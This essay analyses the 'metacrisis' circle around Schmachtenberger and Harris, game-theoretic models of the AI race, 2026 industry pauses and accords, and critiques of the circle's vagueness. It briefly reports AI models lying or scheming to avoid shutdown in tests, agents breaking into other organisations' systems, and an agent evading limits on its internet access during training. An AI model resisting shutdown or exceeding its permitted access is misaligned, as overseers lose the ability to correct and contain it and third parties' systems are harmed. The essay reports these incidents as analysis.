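Harris spoke about the subject again at TED in April 2025. The edited text, *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), describes two axes. Along "Let It Rip", developers publish their models and governments deregulate, until every business, laboratory and sixteen-year-old has the latest AI. The probable result is chaos, with more fraud and hacking, and new biological dangers. Along "Lock It Down", a few trusted companies or a state keep the technology to themselves, probably leading to dystopia. Harris wants a "narrow path" on which responsibility rises with power. TED's page for the talk, *Why AI is our ultimate test and greatest invitation*, showed 382,557 plays about a month later.

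The pair closely resembles the two attractors, oppression and chaos, that Schmachtenberger had described on Harris's podcast four years earlier. Harris probably took it from there, but the text doesn't credit Schmachtenberger, and writers have long looked for freedom somewhere between anarchy and tyranny. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) does so without relying on AI or Schmachtenberger.

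Harris also changed how he classified overly powerful technology companies. In 2021 the center gave China's digital authoritarianism as the example of oppression and Western governments' failure to restrain the market as the example of chaos, so an overly powerful company was a sign of chaos. In the TED talk, such a company is a sign of dystopia, because it hoards power that nobody else can check. The newer version suits AI better, since a company with a million tireless researchers might come to act like a state.

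A society can be far along both of Harris's axes at once, whereas it can settle in only one attractor at a time. Harris didn't draw out this consequence of his choice. If three companies own the most powerful systems and anyone can download one that is a year older, people could suffer corporate domination and automated fraud together. Avoiding one danger wouldn't then mean moving towards the other, and some measures, such as better security for hospitals, would help however AI's power was spread.

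Harris added that both outcomes assume people can control AI, and he cited tests in which models lied or schemed to avoid a shutdown. This danger does not clearly fit either of Schmachtenberger's two attractors, because an uncontrolled AI could arise in an open market or in a government laboratory.

He proposed modest steps: restricting manipulative AI companions for children, making developers liable for their products, protecting whistleblowers and campaigning against mass surveillance. Liability deters ordinary harms much better than catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company gains $10 million by releasing a model a month early, which adds a 1% chance of $2 billion in damage. If it must pay for all the damage, it expects to pay $20 million in damages and will wait. But if the company is worth only $500 million, it expects to pay $5 million and releases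 the model.

Harris cited three precedents to support his hope for more international coordination, of which the Montreal Protocol is the best. The test ban treaty of 1963 reduced fallout, but the nuclear powers moved their tests underground, and most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests came afterwards. Harris also said that the United States and China had coordinated to prevent the editing of human embryos, but they have no treaty on the subject. China jailed the scientist He Jiankui after he produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and the US Congress had separately barred regulators from considering such trials. Both countries held back, but neither stood to gain much by going ahead, so their restraint is weak evidence that they would hold back on AI.

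### A film and a boycott

Harris's TED talk ends with the thought that no spiritual tradition defines wisdom without restraint. The edited text names no source for this, but in March 2026 Harris told Hagens that he had been quoting Schmachtenberger. He also repeated Schmachtenberger's slogan "enlightenment or bust" and his warning that people can't have the power of gods without the wisdom and love to match. The idea of redesign had therefore partly returned, but as a demand for maturity. Harris called AI a "rite of passage" and criticised GDP as a measure of success, but he did not propose another economic system.

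Harris was promoting *The AI Doc*, a documentary due in American cinemas on 27 March. He said its film-makers were fans of the center's podcast and had heard Schmachtenberger on it. The film includes interviews with the heads of several AI companies. Harris hoped it would create common knowledge, so that everyone would know that everyone else had seen the danger.

His model was *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, which the center had already recommended to listeners in 2023. He told Hagens that Soviet citizens later saw the film too, and that it helped bring about the 1986 Reykjavik summit between Reagan and Gorbachev once each side knew the other had watched it. But Soviet television did not show the film until 1987. It may have influenced Reagan directly, since he watched it before the American broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed.

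Harris's account of the industry suggests that common knowledge isn't enough to end the race, as it would be if each company would gladly be careful as long as the others were. He described Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as deeply worried about where AI is going, and said that Amodei races anyway because he thinks the world would be more dangerous with someone less trustworthy in the lead. People who reason like this already know about the danger but need assurance about their rivals. A film can help with that mainly by persuading voters to demand rules that bind all the companies.

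Harris also supports a campaign called the human movement, which encourages boycotts of unsafe AI companies, state laws against legal personhood for AI, and international limits. Hagens asked whether cancelled subscriptions would be too few to matter. Harris estimated that ChatGPT had 50 million subscribers. If a million of them stopped paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, or 2% of its subscription income, but he argued that investors who expect growth would take any fall seriously. As an example, he cited a recent dispute over military use, after which he believed many people had left ChatGPT for Anthropic's Claude. Such a boycott can reward better conduct, but Harris conceded that it also gives the money to another company in the race.

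He thinks only an international agreement can stop the race itself, and he told Hagens that rivals can cooperate on survival even while they fight. He said India and Pakistan had kept a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers for more than 60 years. The treaty survived three wars, but India had suspended it eleven months before the interview came out.

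## The AI race, alignment research and AI governance

The international agreement on AI that Harris hopes for would need penalties if the race between companies is a prisoner's dilemma. If the race is a stag hunt, the agreement would mainly need a way for the companies to check on one another.

Schmachtenberger assumed in 2019 that the AI race was a multipolar trap. On The Jim Rutt Show, he cited Elon Musk, who read Bostrom, came to fear that artificial general intelligence might destroy humanity, and helped found OpenAI in response. Musk later told Joe Rogan that he had spent years asking for safety measures and had more or less given up. Schmachtenberger blamed the advantage of being first, and asked what anyone else could do if one of the most powerful people in the world felt helpless.

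Later events fit his story even better. OpenAI became a leader of the race, and in 2023 Musk founded a competitor, xAI. But people also join a race when they think the danger is small, so we can't tell whether they are trapped without knowing what each would do if the others held back.

### Teams that skimp on safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of a race to develop AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. At a care level of 0.4, the winner's AI has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as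 bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose five teams have an enmity of 1, skill ranges from 0 to 2, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All five choose a care level of 0.4. If one team cuts its care by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, and each extra win is worth 0.4, so its expected payoff rises by 0.002. But it already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The two effects cancel, so no team has a reason to change, and the risk of disaster stays at 60%.

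The formulas give these risks for other cases with the same range of skill:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race also tends to be more dangerous when teams know each other's skill. When every team's skill is public, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that knows a bitter rival is only 0.1 behind therefore takes almost no precautions.

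Extra teams can, however, lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then more likely to be skilled enough not to take risks with safety. The model leaves out most of what diplomats would try, because teams choose how careful to be only once and can't respond to rivals or make agreements.

### When the danger also kills the winner

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, disputes the comparison with an arms race. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, starts with an ordinary arms race between two sides. Building weapons costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then adds a chance that building anything destroys everything, which costs each side 10. If both hold back, both end at 0. Otherwise, each side can expect:

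| Chance of disaster | Builds alone | Builds, and so does the rival | Holds back while the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

With these payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster is below 45%, because each side does better by building regardless of what the other does. Between 45% and 90%, it is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by copying the other. Above 90%, neither side should build, even if the other does.

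Grace made up the payoffs, so the 45% figure is only illustrative. A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), calculates the threshold from how bad a disaster would be relative to how good winning would be. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt at a 10% risk. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. The post notes that Musk and Amodei have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more.

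The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival. But the worse losing would be, the surer a side must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Suppose winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth −9 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If losing is worth −1, a side should hold back once it is 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is worth −5, it has to be 71% sure. Two governments that dread each other's victory could therefore race to a disaster that both would rather avoid, even though they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

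*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which competitors race however large the catastrophe would be. This could happen if a rival is certain to build and just as likely to cause the disaster. Holding back would then make no one safer, so the size of the disaster wouldn't affect the choice.

That reasoning holds only if the rival's decision is fixed, and people often infer that it is fixed from seeing the rival race. Grace (2026) objects in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when racing is against their interests. In her analogy, several cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside its own horse by watching its neighbours do this.

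She also found that racing can be a mistake even against a rival who will never stop. In one of her models, a careful developer faces a reckless one who spends nothing on safety. Unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the careful developer will certainly lose the race if it spends everything on safety. It should still spend everything on safety, because half the benefit of that work reaches the rival and makes the rival's AI much safer. This wouldn't hold if the rival ignored the research or if the careful developer kept it secret.

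### Seeing a rival stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that can watch each other. Each keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop for good, and every improvement adds to the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. A company has reason to continue as long as the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the added risk. If another month of progress would raise all its future profits by 3% and add a 1% risk of disaster, it continues. Once the gain falls to 0.5%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

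If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain, because a company that stops first knows that its rival will see this and have no further reason to continue. If the news takes long enough to reach the rival, both may race until the disaster happens.

Trust also matters, because each company may suspect that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies always race to ruin when trust is low, and that two rational companies will probably stop when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either can happen, and faster detection can at first make things worse because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

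Armstrong and colleagues found that it is dangerous for teams to know how capable their rivals are, whereas Fudenberg and Koh mostly found that it helps to know whether a rival has stopped. These results are compatible, so an inspector should report whether a company is keeping its promises but reveal as little as possible about how close it is to a breakthrough.

Even perfect cooperation between the two companies might not protect anyone else. In the example, they accept a 1% risk of disaster each month for a 3% gain in profits. If the disaster would also kill everyone who owns no shares, the public would want them to stop much sooner. A company with no competitors would also accept some of this risk, so the trap doesn't explain all of it. A treaty that only helped the companies trust each other would leave the public in danger.

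### The evidence from 2026

At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers don't show which game they are in, because people in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer that everyone hold back. A more revealing question is whether either would secretly resume once the others had stopped.

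A month later, in February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This was the year's best support for Schmachtenberger's view. The new policy is close to the rule that Armstrong and colleagues derived for a leader whose rivals' skill is public, under which the leader takes less care when its lead is smaller.

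Events over the summer were evidence on the other side. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI said in its post *Path to Astra* that it then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

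OpenAI went further in September. After an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, the company said it would pause most remaining work in which its most capable models use tools. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits people had set for it.

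So companies can stop alone, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI did so while Anthropic released a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September. But these pauses dealt with dangers that could also hurt the company. An agent that breaks into other people's computers brings lawsuits and investigations, and few businesses want to buy a model that exceeds its instructions. A company would find it harder to give up a model that its customers wanted and that endangered mainly other people. OpenAI may also find it harder to continue its latest pause for months.

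People in the industry also began to ask for a joint slowdown. Employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

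Evaluators would be most useful in a stag hunt, since they can show each company that the others are being careful. Accepting them is also a small sacrifice compared with slowing down, which may be why Anthropic could promise to do so without other companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made a similar unilateral promise about the pace of development.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed three days later. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to his company's own delay. He is right that a company can handle some dangers alone, but his example has the same limitation as the other pauses. His refusal also makes agreement harder for everyone else. If a slowdown required every leading company to join, one refusal would prevent it. A smaller group could still slow down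 if Meta were too far behind to profit, but the group would have to be confident of that.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press and *Forbes* report that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. An auditor could help the companies trust one another, but a company that would profit from breaking the accord needs a stronger reason to comply. Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI, so he is unlikely to provide that reason soon. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

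The United States and China have also started to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither limits AI development, as Reuters and Axios describe them. The incident channel is still valuable if it lets one government explain that an escaped agent wasn't an attack. Grace pointed out in 2022 that if Americans would slow down were it not for China, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so. Either government could make that proposal in the new dialogue.

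The record so far fits a mixture of motives better than a single trap. Companies stop when a danger threatens them directly and agree to measures that require little sacrifice, but they have not yet given up much for the sake of outsiders. Schmachtenberger's argument is strongest on this last point, though a company that simply cares more about its profits than about strangers would behave the same way.

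### Alignment research and the institutions around it

Most alignment researchers try to make an AI system do what its developers or humanity intend, while Schmachtenberger wants to change the competition among developers. These aims overlap, because better technical methods also change the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a new method that halves the advantage a team gets by skipping precautions doubles the relative importance of skill. With five bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's skill, this lowers the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%, even though the teams are just as hostile to each other.

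Alignment alone wouldn't end the competition. Even if every AI were perfectly obedient, a company could order its AI to take over a market, and a state could order its AI to design weapons. If civilization were redesigned, researchers would still need to work out how to give an AI its goals.

AI safety researchers Jan Kulveit and colleagues come closest to joining the two approaches. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

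Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds. The economic and political changes also reinforce each other. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and AI then replaces most workers. The government now depends on a few companies that own the AI, so it will give their interests more weight, and they can use that influence to make it harder for voters to tax them.

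Schmachtenberger could accept nearly all of this, but he disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about the present. He describes the market as a kind of superintelligence that already works against human interests, while they think today's institutions serve people imperfectly but substantially, and could stop doing so. Their account offers clearer warning signs, such as a fall in the share of income that comes from work or in the share of important decisions made by people. Institutions might not abandon people they no longer need, however. Norway remained a democracy after growing rich on oil, which requires few workers, though its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil.

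### What effective altruists made of the metacrisis

In 2023, someone started an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum by asking why its members ignored the metacrisis. They argued that civilization can't become resilient unless people deal with the causes behind its crises, and wondered whether effective altruists were too attached to technological solutions to notice this.

Several replies were sympathetic. One person thought the forum underrated coordination problems and would have made them the top priority if powerful AI were further away. But this person argued that reforming broken institutions requires working ones, and preferred to expand those that already work. Another called trust a neglected cause because a lack of it hinders work on problems ranging from nuclear weapons to AI. That commenter estimated a 50% chance that civilization would permanently lose abilities within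 30 years, and thought that saving individual lives meant little if the systems supporting everyone were failing.

The doubters wanted to know what to do differently. One liked approval voting, which lets people vote for any number of candidates, because it offers a specific solution to a specific problem, but saw less use in questioning the idea of money. A member who had studied Game B was 75% confident that civilizations like ours don't inherently destroy themselves. Another agreed that many problems could eventually cause an existential catastrophe and contribute to one another, but expected the danger from AI to arrive first.

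A later post made the case for attention through a fictional dialogue. Diego, who works on AI alignment, tells his boss Amina that their method will help only if every developer uses it, and that competition gives developers reasons not to. Like Harris and Raskin, he compares tackling dangers one by one to whack-a-mole, and he proposes working on the culture that produces them. He scores this work 10 out of 10 for scale and 9 for neglect, but only 2 for how easily anyone could make progress. He asks only that Amina include the idea among those that effective altruists take seriously, not that she change jobs.

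Amina objects that AI may transform the world within a few years, and compares slow cultural work to prescribing a low-fat diet to a patient having a heart attack, who needs a defibrillator. One commenter who was previously more hopeful about the circle agreed with her. If a cultural programme takes 30 years to work, and there is a 70% chance that dangerous AI arrives sooner, the programme has only a 30% chance of helping. To be equally worthwhile, it must do more than three times as much good when it does help as a faster project would do on average.

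Diego replies that AI may take longer than she expects and that culture now changes very fast, as internet jokes show. Another commenter notes that he uses "culture" in two senses. Jokes and fashions change in a month, but he had blamed AI risk on people's deepest assumptions, which may take generations to change. His point about timing is better, because nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and it makes sense for some people to prepare for a later date. Public opinion can also shift quickly without a change in anyone's worldview, and that shift may be enough to pass a law.

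The commenter who agreed with Amina also worried that the word "metacrisis" implies all threats are equally serious, when some are much larger. Threats with a common cause can still differ in severity. If competition produces both plastic waste and a race to build superintelligence, someone who can work on only one of them still has to compare them. Diego could answer that his programme would reduce both, but it would then have to reduce the larger threat by more than a project aimed directly at that threat.

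Diego argued that this civilization will fall because all earlier ones did, and that a new culture could save it. In the sharpest reply, the commenter said that if civilizations with very different cultures all collapsed, changing the culture probably won't help. If culture does decide whether a civilization survives, the fall of Rome is weak evidence about a society with another culture. Diego could answer this objection by finding something harmful that all those cultures shared, such as rivalry, but he would also have to show that it caused their collapse.

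### What each view would have governments do

The disagreements about the race lead to different policies:

| View | Policies it favours |
|---|---|
| One country must win the race | Few rules at home, and measures that slow down rivals |
| The race is a prisoner's dilemma | Binding limits, with penalties for whoever breaks them |
| The race is a stag hunt | Inspections, shared evidence of danger, and pledges that take effect once rivals sign |
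| Companies ignore harm to outsiders | Licences and legal liability, whatever rivals do |
| The main problem is technical | Money for alignment research, and tests before release |
| People may gradually lose influence | Tracking how much AI decides, and protecting people's power to overrule it |
| AI is part of a metacrisis | A slowdown now, and changes to ownership, incentives and education over decades |

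The first row describes what *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "AGI Racing", the view that a government, usually the American one, should try to build AGI before anyone else. This view conflicts with nearly all the other rows, since rules at home slow the country down and hostile measures abroad increase enmity. The essay argues that racing has severe problems even when judged by national self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

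Most of the other policies can work together. A licence can require an inspection, and an inspection is more useful when researchers know what to test for. The clearest conflict is over how many developers there should be. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In their model, going from five bitter rivals to two can eliminate the risk of disaster if no team knows its own skill or its rivals'. Schmachtenberger would see two organisations with enormous power and little to restrain them. A government that arranged such a merger would therefore have to decide who could inspect, overrule and break up the new company.

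## The charges of vagueness, untestability and guru worship

Even Rutt's friends complained that they couldn't tell what Game B was. Commenting on Rowson's obituary, one of them recalled a roast where everyone seemed to be asking, "What the hell even is GameB, man?" Doubters on the Effective Altruism Forum also had trouble telling what the metacrisis was. Other critics say that the circle's claims are untestable, or that its best-known speakers are gurus whose listeners mistake obscurity for depth. People often make these charges together, but neither vagueness nor uncritical admirers would prove a claim false or the argument for it bad.

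### What plain words would lose

On The Jim Rutt Show in 2019, Schmachtenberger described his aim as "omni-consideration of the agents leading to omni-positivity of choice-making". In plain words, he wanted people to think about everyone their choices affect, so that those choices are good for everyone. The plain version means the same thing and makes two difficulties easier to see.

One difficulty is that very few choices are good for everyone. Suppose a bus lane saves 1,000 passengers ten minutes a day but costs one shop £300 a week in lost trade. If "omni-positivity" means that nobody may lose, the city has to compensate the shopkeeper or give up the lane, but if it means only that the gains must outweigh the losses, the city can build the lane and pay nothing. The other is that considerate people can still do harm by mistake. Rutt saw this at once and answered "Sounds nice, but how do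 we do it", since nobody can foresee what a change to a complex system will lead to.

Rowson's latest definition of the metacrisis, in *Prefixing the World*, is harder to put into plain language. He calls it a "historically specific" threat to truth, beauty and goodness, and blames "our persistent misunderstanding, misvaluing, and misappropriating of reality". Roughly, people get the world wrong, care about the wrong things and take what they shouldn't, and this now endangers what is best in life. This paraphrase loses some of the rhythm and perhaps a hint that the three faults are one. But it makes it easier to ask what is specific to this period, since people have always misunderstood the world, and who has wrongly taken what from whom. Rowson says the definition may change. He also warns against getting "high on meta", which he thinks can become an escape from lived experience into abstraction.

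Some of the borrowed technical terms are misleading as well as unnecessary. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that when anyone can cheat, the "strange attractor" is for everybody to cheat. But in mathematics, a system on a strange attractor never settles down or repeats itself, whereas a world where everyone keeps cheating is in a stable state. "Generator function" is harmless by comparison. Programmers already use it for code that produces one value after another, which is a fair image for one cause with many effects.

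Rowson's defence of new terms comes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that people need new expressions when they discover important new connections between ideas. This is right, and "sensemaking" is a good example. In Drossbucket's *Speedrun sensemaking* (2021), a sympathetic blogger who had attended a workshop with the word in its title set a one-hour timer to find out what it meant. The organisational theorist Karl Weick had given it a fairly exact use decades earlier. In 1993 he analysed a 1949 forest fire in Montana that killed thirteen men. They had expected a routine fire. When it came towards them, their foreman burned a patch of grass and told them to lie down in the ashes, where the main fire would find no fuel. The order made no sense to them and they ran. The foreman survived. Weick needed a word for how a group settles what kind of situation it is in, and "knowledge"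 or "communication" wouldn't have done as well, because the men had heard the order clearly.

Hall defends vagueness differently. A note on mythos.one quotes him as saying that anyone who discusses Game B with the concepts of Game A "may very well be poisoning the well". New ideas do sometimes strain old words, but ordinary language can probably convey a new way of running a village, since Einstein used it to explain relativity to general readers. He used a train, an embankment and two flashes of lightning to show why two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another.

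A listener's feeling that a passage is profound is poor evidence that it means something. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, showed people grammatical sentences assembled at random from buzzwords, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". About a quarter of the participants in the first experiment rated them at least fairly profound on average. This doesn't show that Schmachtenberger's sentences are empty, and the one about omni-consideration isn't. Someone could test a passage by asking twenty of his regular listeners to write down separately what it means and comparing their answers.

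### Which claims events could refute

The circle's claims vary a great deal in how exposed they are to evidence:

| Claim | Could events count against it? |
|---|---|
| About 30% of top executives at the largest companies are sociopaths | Yes, researchers can check now |
| Better energy efficiency makes people use more energy overall | Yes, researchers can check now |
| A few million people will live outside any Game A state by about 2045 | Yes, by about 2045 |
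| China's surveillance model will fail because it innovates too slowly | Yes, if somebody adds a date and a measure |
| Catastrophic risks grow more probable every year | Yes, if somebody lists the risks and estimates each |
| The world's crises share a cause | Yes, if somebody says which crises would ease once that cause weakened |
| A civilization of rivals will eventually destroy itself | No, since it could always happen later |
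| Game B will outcompete exploitative systems | No, as long as winning is part of its definition |
| Game A's concepts distort Game B | No, since a critic may always have used the wrong concepts |

Schmachtenberger claims that his list of generators is complete and that safety analysis is NP-hard. These claims don't belong in the table because they require proofs, and he hasn't published any.

The first two claims in the table look exaggerated. Schmachtenberger gave Rutt the 30% figure from memory. In 2010, Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 managers and executives whom their companies had picked for leadership training, and about 4% reached the usual threshold for psychopathy. That is far below 30%, but it's several times the rate in the general population, which is consistent with his point that such people tend to rise. He also said that when energy efficiency improves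 by 20%, people end up using more energy than before. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in 2021 and concluded that this rebound in energy use may cancel more than half of the expected savings. If it cancels 60% of a 20% saving, energy use still falls by 8%.

A claim about eventual collapse becomes testable once its author names a yearly risk. At 5% a year, civilization would have an 8% chance of lasting fifty years. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 5% and 0.1% equally likely, and then lived through fifty years without a collapse, should end up about 93% confident in the lower figure. *A Journey to GameB* deserves some credit for guessing at dates, which gave later readers a way to tell if it was wrong.

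### The prediction about China

Schmachtenberger made his clearest forecast in the same 2019 interview. He described China's strategy as watching everybody and taking power away from anyone who looks dangerous. He thought this might prevent multipolar traps, but that the system would "inexorably collapse" anyway. He argued that markets and other bottom-up processes innovate better than planners, so a state that controls them too tightly can't keep up with a changing world. He called this failing to "Red Queen dynamics", after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place.

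So far China hasn't fallen behind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a downloadable model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model on several mathematics and programming tests. In 2026, Chinese companies make many of the strongest downloadable models, although the best American models, which can't be downloaded, are still ahead. China rose from 14th in 2019 to 10th in 2025 in a United Nations agency's ranking of countries by innovation.

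There is also evidence against the mechanism from one industry, in which surveillance encouraged innovation. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues studied Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. After winning contracts from the security services, the companies produced more new software, including products for ordinary businesses. Access to the state's enormous collections of images probably helped.

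Schmachtenberger could reply that the prediction had no date, so China may still fail in 2040 or 2080. He could also reply that China's AI companies compete fiercely, so their success may be due to markets that the government left alone. The second reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim to one about a more tightly controlled country than China turned out to be. If Chinese companies had lagged, the cause would also have been hard to identify, because the United States has restricted their access to advanced chips since 2022. Anyone who still believes the prediction could make it testable by predicting, for example, that China will drop out of the top twenty countries for innovation by 2035 if its surveillance is at least as strict as it is today.

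### Attention instead of forecasts

A more general reply is that nobody can forecast complex systems, so a diagnosis of one should help people decide where to look rather than predict what will happen and when. Rutt, who already thought chaotic systems were unpredictable, told Schmachtenberger that they are even harder to predict when they include people who plot against each other.

This excuses the missing dates. Seismologists can't say when the next earthquake will strike San Francisco either, and builders there are still wise to listen to them. But seismologists do give probabilities. In 2014 the United States Geological Survey and its partners put the chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the region at 72% over the following thirty years. Seismologists also predict which ground will shake hardest, and people can check that after a single earthquake. Someone who believes in multipolar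 traps could make and test a similar comparison, such as that pollution will be worse in industries where cheating is harder to detect.

The reply also undermines Schmachtenberger's own prediction, because if complex systems are unpredictable, he can't know that this one will "inexorably" collapse. He can still say that rivalry and powerful technology are a dangerous combination that deserves attention. That claim is well worth making, but it gives much less support for abolishing private property.

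Some useful ideas, including the multipolar trap, can't be refuted by any event. The arithmetic of the ten firms on the river is true whatever happens to real rivers. If a fishery recovers without an agreement, that shows only that the arithmetic didn't describe that fishery. This isn't a problem as long as people who use the term are willing to say that some cases aren't traps.

### Decoding the Gurus

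The best-known critics of the circle's style are Christopher Kavanagh, an anthropologist, and Matthew Browne, a psychologist, who host Decoding the Gurus, a podcast about people they call "secular gurus". In September 2022 they discussed a film in which Schmachtenberger, Hall and Jamie Wheal spend two hours and forty minutes discussing what sensemaking is. Rebel Wisdom's *Making sense of sensemaking* had presented the three as among "the world's foremost systems thinkers and futurists". The hosts' summary, *Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal & Jordan Hall* (2022), compares defining sensemaking to stapling a jellyfish to a wall, and mocks Hall for saying that no one can simply be told what it is. In the summary they accuse the three of being obscure but not of exploiting anyone.

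Kavanagh and Browne (2025) returned to Hall that September in *A Sense-Making Odyssey, Part 2*, which covered his conversation with Vervaeke and the psychologist Jordan Peterson. They joked about how many more words and concepts the three could "stretch to breaking point".

They judge their subjects with what they call the Gurometer. Decoding the Gurus' *Gurometer* episode on two other people goes through eleven traits:

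- "Galaxy-brainness", cultishness and hostility to the establishment.
- Grievance-mongering, narcissism and a "Cassandra complex".
- Revolutionary theories, pseudo-profound bullshit and conspiracy-mongering.
- Excessive profiteering and moral grandstanding.

*Low quality pundits are getting insanely rich* (2022), an interview in Flux, uses "galaxy-brainness" to mean claiming a general understanding of every subject, and gives the example of the wellness author Deepak Chopra linking quantum mechanics to consciousness. A critic could find some of this in Schmachtenberger's talk with Rutt, which covers evolution, thermodynamics, drug patents and personality disorders in about an hour. At the start, he names four sources on how civilizations collapse, including Tainter and Jean Baudrillard, without saying where they disagree. But a theory about what many crises have in common has to cover many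 fields, so the useful test is whether specialists in each field accept the part that concerns them.

Most of the traits describe how a person behaves, and are little help in judging whether the person is right. Ignaz Semmelweis would have scored badly, because he had a revolutionary theory that doctors were infecting mothers with their unwashed hands, believed the establishment was suppressing it, and called his opponents murderers. But his theory was correct, and after he made doctors at his Vienna clinic wash in a chlorine solution, deaths among the mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to just over 1% in 1848. A "Cassandra complex" is an especially awkward trait to count against people who study catastrophes, because giving unwelcome warnings is their job.

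Petrovič (2022), a former cult member, raised other objections in *Nara's Commentary on the Gurometer*, a half-joking response to an older version of the criteria. To Petrovič, much of the description of cultishness seemed to fit the Catholic Church equally well. Kavanagh and Browne admitted that ordinary pundits also have the traits and that gurus merely have more of them, but didn't say how much more. Petrovič would instead look at how disillusioned people are when they leave, because in Petrovič's former cult the gurus' former personal servants told the worst stories, while distant followers were the most devoted.

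By that standard, Game B looks fairly harmless. Its first group ended in quarrels, and Rutt told everyone to spread the ideas on their own, which a cult leader would be unlikely to do. He told Schmachtenberger that members all took the title of "peer" and felt a strong duty to treat one another as equals, whatever their wealth or status. Laurenson remembered Rutt with affection despite her frustration with the circle's conversations. These are only a few cases, and people who left unhappily may have said nothing in public.

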